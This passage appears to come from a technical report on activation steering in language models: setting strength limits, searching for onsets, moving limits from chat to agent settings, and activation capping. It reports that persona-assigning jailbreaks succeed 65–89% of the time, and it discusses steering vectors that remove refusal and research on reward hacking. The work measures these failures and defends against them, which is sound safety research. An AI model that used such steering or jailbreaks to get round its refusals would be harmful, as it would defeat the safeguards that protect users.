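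Repeated runs of the same model ended in similar places, so even clear end states would not show a switch between two stable states. When different models were paired, Claude Haiku drew others toward its style, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily, so where a model ends up depends partly on the messages it keeps receiving.

### Telling the patterns apart

The Assistant Axis regression and the alternating argument fit best with a model that responds to the latest message. The coding sessions look like an early shift that levels off. The ADHD persona is the best evidence for an effect that accumulates over many turns, although the persona fades quickly after each reminder, which could also mean that the model follows whatever is most recent. None of these studies demonstrates that behavior switches at a threshold.

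Averages by turn can hide sudden jumps, so researchers would need the position at every turn of each conversation, and a controlled disturbance. They could copy a conversation midway, insert one practical question into one copy, and then give both copies the same remaining user messages. Each pattern predicts a different course for the gap between the copies:

| Pattern | Gap between the copies after the inserted question |
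|---|---|
| Running sum | Stays the same |
| Response to the latest message | Disappears at the next message |
| Leveling off through a leak | Shrinks over several turns |
| Switch | Closes if small, but stays if large enough to change the end state |

Repeating each copy several times would separate these effects from random variation between replies. The user messages have to be fixed in advance, since a simulated user would react to the changed replies and so influence the model too. Lu and colleagues replayed fixed messages in their case studies, and the conversations still made sense.

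## Predicting and limiting the effect of an intervention

If a tester knows how an effect builds up, they can predict it at settings they have not tried and limit the steering accordingly. The steering strength that keeps an unwanted behavior below 1%, for example, depends on the context, the length of the answer and the environment in which the model runs.

### A limit from the log-odds

If the log-odds rise in a straight line, a few strengths are enough to fit it. In the additive formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, with the earlier illustrative constants (a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and an exponent of 0.5), the log-odds at strength m after N examples are

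2m − 6 + √N

A probability of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, so the highest strength that keeps the behavior below 1% is about 0.7 − √N/2.

| Examples in the prompt | Highest strength that stays below 1% | Probability at strength 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1% |
| 4 | −0.3 | 7% |
| 25 | −1.8 | 60% |
| 49 | −2.8 | 92% |
| 100 | −4.3 | 99.5% |

A steering strength of 0.7 passes the test on an empty context but produces the behavior 60% of the time after 25 examples. Keeping the rate below 1% after 25 examples requires steering away from the behavior, at a strength of −1.8. Even without steering, the rate rises above 1% at the second example.

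The limit in the last row is unusable because the S-curve held only for strengths up to 3 in either direction for some personas and up to 1.5 for others. The formula therefore supports a limit for up to 54 examples with the wider range and only 19 with the narrower one. With more examples, the tester would have to shorten the context or find another safeguard.

Small measurement errors also grow as a forecast extends further beyond the measured strengths. Suppose a tester measures the log-odds at strengths 0 and 1, each with a typical error of 0.3, and extends the line to strength 3. The forecast then has a typical error of 1.1, so if it is 50%, the true probability could easily be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Taking the second measurement at strength 2 instead reduces the error to about 0.5.

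Differences between prompts make the limit less safe than it looks. If the prompts' starting log-odds vary around −6 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a typical prompt has a 1% chance of the behavior at strength 0.7, but the average chance across all prompts is 2.6%. About one prompt in 44 has a chance above 17%. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than individual results, so a safety limit should be based on the most susceptible prompts.

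### A limit for the whole answer

An intervention can change many answers even if its effect on each token is limited. Under random commitment, a 0.5% chance of switching at each token switches 63% of answers within 200 tokens. Adding one unit to the log-odds raises the chance per token to 1.35% and the share of switched answers to 93%.

To keep the share of answers that switch below a small limit, the chance of switching at each token has to stay below roughly that limit divided by the number of tokens in an answer. For a 1% limit and 200-token answers, this is 0.005% per token, which is 4.6 lower in log-odds than 0.5%. For answers ten times as long, the log-odds have to be another 2.3 lower. If each unit of steering strength adds 2 to the log-odds, this further reduction requires lowering the strength by 1.15.

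Testing individual tokens takes as much work as testing complete answers. To support a per-token limit of 0.005% with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 60,000 tokens without a switch, which is the length of 300 answers. Finding no switch in 300 complete answers supports the 1% limit directly, without assuming that every token carries the same risk.

The assumption of a constant risk per token matters when the tester extrapolates to longer answers. Multiplying the risk per token by the length overstates the chance of a switch if most switches happen in the opening words, and understates it if the risk per token rises as steered text accumulates. To help check the assumption, the tester can plot the logarithm of the share of answers that have not yet switched against the number of tokens. A constant risk gives a straight line.

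Leaky integration allows a different forecast. If the average shift is S₁ after n tokens and S₂ after 2n, it will level off at

S₁ / (2 − S₂/S₁)

With the earlier values φ = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the shift is 1.30 after 10 tokens and 1.76 after 20, and the formula gives a final shift of 2.0. Halving the strength would limit the final shift to 1.0.

This forecast fails when the leak is slow. At φ = 0.99, the ratio S₂/S₁ over the same tokens is 1.90. Overestimating it by 5% would make the forecast more than 200 times too large. A ratio near 2 means the test was too short to show where the effect levels off.

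### Finding an onset by search

When weak steering does not change a model's behavior, as in Liu's tests, stronger steering may still change it. The results at low strength can't be extrapolated to predict where that change begins, so testers have to look for it by trying higher strengths.

Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used a search that suits this purpose. They wanted simulated people with chosen attitudes to risk. Llama 3.3 70B had to choose between a guaranteed 50 units of play money and a 50% chance of a prize. The researchers varied the prize to find the switching point, where the model took the gamble half of the time. They then adjusted the steering until the switching point matched their target:

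1. They measured the switching point at a coarse grid of strengths.
2. They found two strengths whose switching points lay on either side of the target.
3. They repeatedly tested a strength between the two and kept the half of the interval that still contained the target.
4. They stopped when the switching point was within a fixed tolerance of the target.

The experiments used the same random seeds at every strength, which reduces the chance of mistaking sampling noise for an effect of steering. The search placed switching points at values from about 30 to 200 units, with a mean error of about 2 units. The same procedure also moved switching points across a wide range in the smaller Qwen 2 7B.

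A search cannot reach a target beyond the point where steering saturates. When Fan and colleagues steered for creativity on a ten-point scale, a target of 9 produced an average score of about 8.2, and a target of 3 produced about 4.0. A search result also applies only to the set-up in which it was found. Without steering, the same Llama model switched at about 125 units in one set-up and at about 100 in another with different serving software and a different answer format. This difference is much larger than the search error.

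To find an onset, a tester can start with a coarse grid, doubling the steering strength at each step until the text collapses. This grid has at least two points inside a fivefold window like those Liu found for single neurons. Once the tester has one strength without the behavior and a higher one with it, they can repeatedly halve the interval between them. Five halvings reduce the interval 0.2–0.4 to a width of about 0.006. Halving works only if the behavior stays present above its onset, which the coarse grid helps to check.

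The limit should then be far enough below the onset to allow for differences between prompts and answer lengths. The onset for Liu's English-to-Chinese neuron fell from a cosine of 0.28 with one-token answers to 0.20 with longer ones, so a limit on steering strength based on one-token answers would have been about 40% too high.

If the safeguard will run in use, it should also run during the search. Eshraghi and colleagues used a similar halving search to set the share of tokens that their controller steers. They kept steering on during the search because steering one token changes how the controller treats later ones. On new prompts, the share stayed within 0.04 of its target.

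### Carrying a limit into another setting

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, the dose required for a given effect, from its efficacy, the largest effect it can produce. The distinction matters when someone moves a steering vector from ordinary chat to a tool-using agent. The shift in midpoint that Pinto measured is a change in potency.

The tops of the fitted curves differed by at most 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Pinto does not conclude that the vectors had equal efficacy. When steering removes refusal, for instance, both curves end near zero refusal no matter how much refusal there was to remove. Pinto separately checks whether the output is still coherent at a given strength, and calls this "coherent efficacy".

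A common shortcut is to divide the effect on the agent by the effect in chat at a single strength. In all five cases that Pinto could score, this ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others:

| Model | Purpose of the vector | Change in midpoint, chat to agent | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Induce the behavior | +21% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Induce the behavior | −37% | 0.84 to 10.05 |
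| Qwen2.5-7B | Remove refusal | −64% | 0.87 to 2.61 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Remove refusal | −31% | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Induce the behavior | no clear change | 0.91 to 2.01 |

Opposite changes in potency can also produce nearly the same ratio. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at strength 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B at strength 53, when both were near the top of their curves, but the Llama agent needed more steering than in chat and the Qwen agent needed less. The increase in the steering Llama needed is less certain than the decrease for Qwen, because its confidence interval just includes zero under a stricter rule about which strengths to fit.

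Because of these shifts, a limit on steering strength that works in one setting can fail in another. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, a strength of 25 is below the midpoint for inducing the behavior in the chat setting (33.0) but above it in the agent setting (20.6).

Rescaling the steering strength does not solve this. The residual stream was 9% to 14% shorter in the agents than in chat, so a steering vector of fixed size was larger relative to it. If that explained the shifts, every agent would have needed less steering, but the Llama agent needed more.

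Pinto also tried to predict the shifts before running the agents. The predictor ranked the first four models perfectly, and still did so when a fifth was added. It then predicted that Gemma-3-12B would need more steering as an agent, but the model needed 38% less. Pinto therefore recommends sweeping the steering strength in the deployment setting as well as in chat.

### Limiting the activation instead of the push

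Activation capping keeps the component of the activations along a chosen direction within a set range. Unlike ordinary steering, it edits an activation only when the component leaves that range. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) compares the two kinds of limit, a cap and a floor, with plain addition. With an addition of 3 and limits at 10, the component changes as follows:

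| Component before | After addition | After a cap | After a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 14 | 17 | 10 | 14 |

Adding a steering vector shifts the activation at every token by the same amount but does not limit the resulting value. The study uses caps to limit unwanted content in a model's reasoning and a floor to add references to its developer's rules.

Lu and colleagues introduced capping to keep models near their default persona. In the terms of the table, their version is a floor, since it stops the component along the Assistant Axis from falling too low:

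h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the residual stream, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the component of h along v, and τ is the lower limit on that component. If τ is 10 and the component is 7, the minimum of 7 − 10 and 0 is −3, so the edit adds 3v and raises the component to 10. If the component is 12, the minimum of 12 − 10 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

To set the limit, Lu and colleagues took 912,000 samples of the models answering as the default assistant or as other characters. They tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the component along the axis, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between safety and capability. They describe the 1st percentile as stricter, so they seem to count percentiles down from the assistant end, which would put about three-quarters of the samples below the chosen limit. This limit is also close to the average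 for ordinary assistant answers. Capping at this level therefore corrects the models often, even in normal use.

Capping a single layer was not enough, so the researchers tried capping blocks of neighboring layers at different depths, with a separate axis computed for every layer. They applied the cap at every token. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

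The test of capping used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that assigns the model a persona. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded in 65% to 89% of cases across the study's three models, so a reduction of that size would leave roughly 26% to 35%. When the models received the same questions without a jailbreak, they gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

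The cost to capability appeared to be negligible. Lu and colleagues measured it on samples from four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ability | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved some scores. However, they compared settings by the sum of the changes, so a gain on one benchmark can hide a loss on another. They also chose the best settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the results on new prompts will probably be somewhat worse.

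The researchers then replayed problem conversations with capping, using the same user messages. Qwen's replies no longer supported a user's delusions about having awakened it, and Llama's replies treated suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Capping along the main direction of variation among personas, which is similar to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful answers less than capping along the Assistant Axis itself.

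The limit on the activation is exact, but it limits behavior only to the extent that the activation predicts behavior. If what a direction represents changes during a conversation, as Lampinen and colleagues found for truthfulness, the behavior can change while the component stays in range. The method also doesn't limit the size of the edit. If the component falls to −50, a floor at 10 adds 60, which could itself push the text toward collapse.

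The cap also limits the readings only on the tokens it edits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) replayed one of these conversations with Qwen 3 32B and capped only the tokens the model generated. The model's replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis, while the readings on the user's messages hardly changed. A monitor that averages the readings across both would therefore understate the effect on the replies.

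### What a stability guarantee covers

The rule with memory that Eshraghi and colleagues tested is a feedback controller. It combines the error e, the gap between a target alignment and the current one, with a running average of recent errors, ē, and steers each token with probability

p = p₀ + κₚ·e + κᵢ·ē

where p₀ sets the base rate, and the gains κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the controller reacts to the current and the average error. It replaces any result below 0 or above 1 with the nearest of these limits.

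Feedback of this kind can overcorrect and oscillate. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that their feedback remains stable if alignment follows the leaky equation and the gains are small enough. One condition is that g·κₚ must not exceed φ. Another is an upper limit on κᵢ, which is higher when the running average has a longer memory.

Within this region, the average alignment settles at a fixed level, generally not the target, and the variance around it stays bounded. In an illustrative case with φ = 0.9, g = 0.2, no base rate, an unsteered level of 0 and the published gains (κₚ = 1 and κᵢ = 0.2), the average alignment settles at about 0.53, below the published target of 0.75. A higher κᵢ would narrow the gap, but no allowed value closes it.

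Individual tokens can fall far from the average even when the variance is bounded. If the deviations are normally distributed, about one token in 740 falls more than three standard deviations below the average. Under random commitment, one such token could switch the answer.

The proof also assumes that the steering probability stays between 0 and 1 without being clipped. With κₚ = 1, a change in alignment of one standard deviation moves the probability across that whole range. If alignment is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, at most about 38% of tokens fall inside the range, ignoring the small term for past errors. The proof may therefore not apply to much of an ordinary answer. Eshraghi and colleagues state that it covers the linear model and is not a worst-case guarantee for real text generation. Their evidence that the controller works comes from their experiments.

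### An order for the tests

1. **Measure the behavior without steering.** Use the prompts, software and answer length of the real application. If repeated runs differ by more than the limit allows, no forecast about steering will be precise enough.
2. **Fit the log-odds for each prompt.** Use at least five strengths, but leave the strongest out of the fit and predict it. If the prediction misses by much more than the measurement error, the line bends, and weak steering does not predict strong steering.
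3. **Repeat the sweep with longer contexts.** The additive formula is unreliable if extra context changes the slope of the line instead of only moving it up or down.
4. **Search the generated text for an onset.** Double the strength until the text collapses, then narrow the interval. If the behavior appears where the fitted line puts it far below 1%, discard the line. If it appears, vanishes and returns, the halving search is invalid too.
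5. **Generate answers at full length.** Plot the share that has not yet switched. If its logarithm does not fall in a straight line, do not extrapolate to longer answers.
6. **Sweep again in every new setting.** If the midpoint has moved, the old limit no longer holds, even if the effects happen to match at one strength.
7. **Add the cap or controller and repeat steps 4 and 5.** If the behavior still appears while the activations stay in range, limiting that direction does not limit the behavior.
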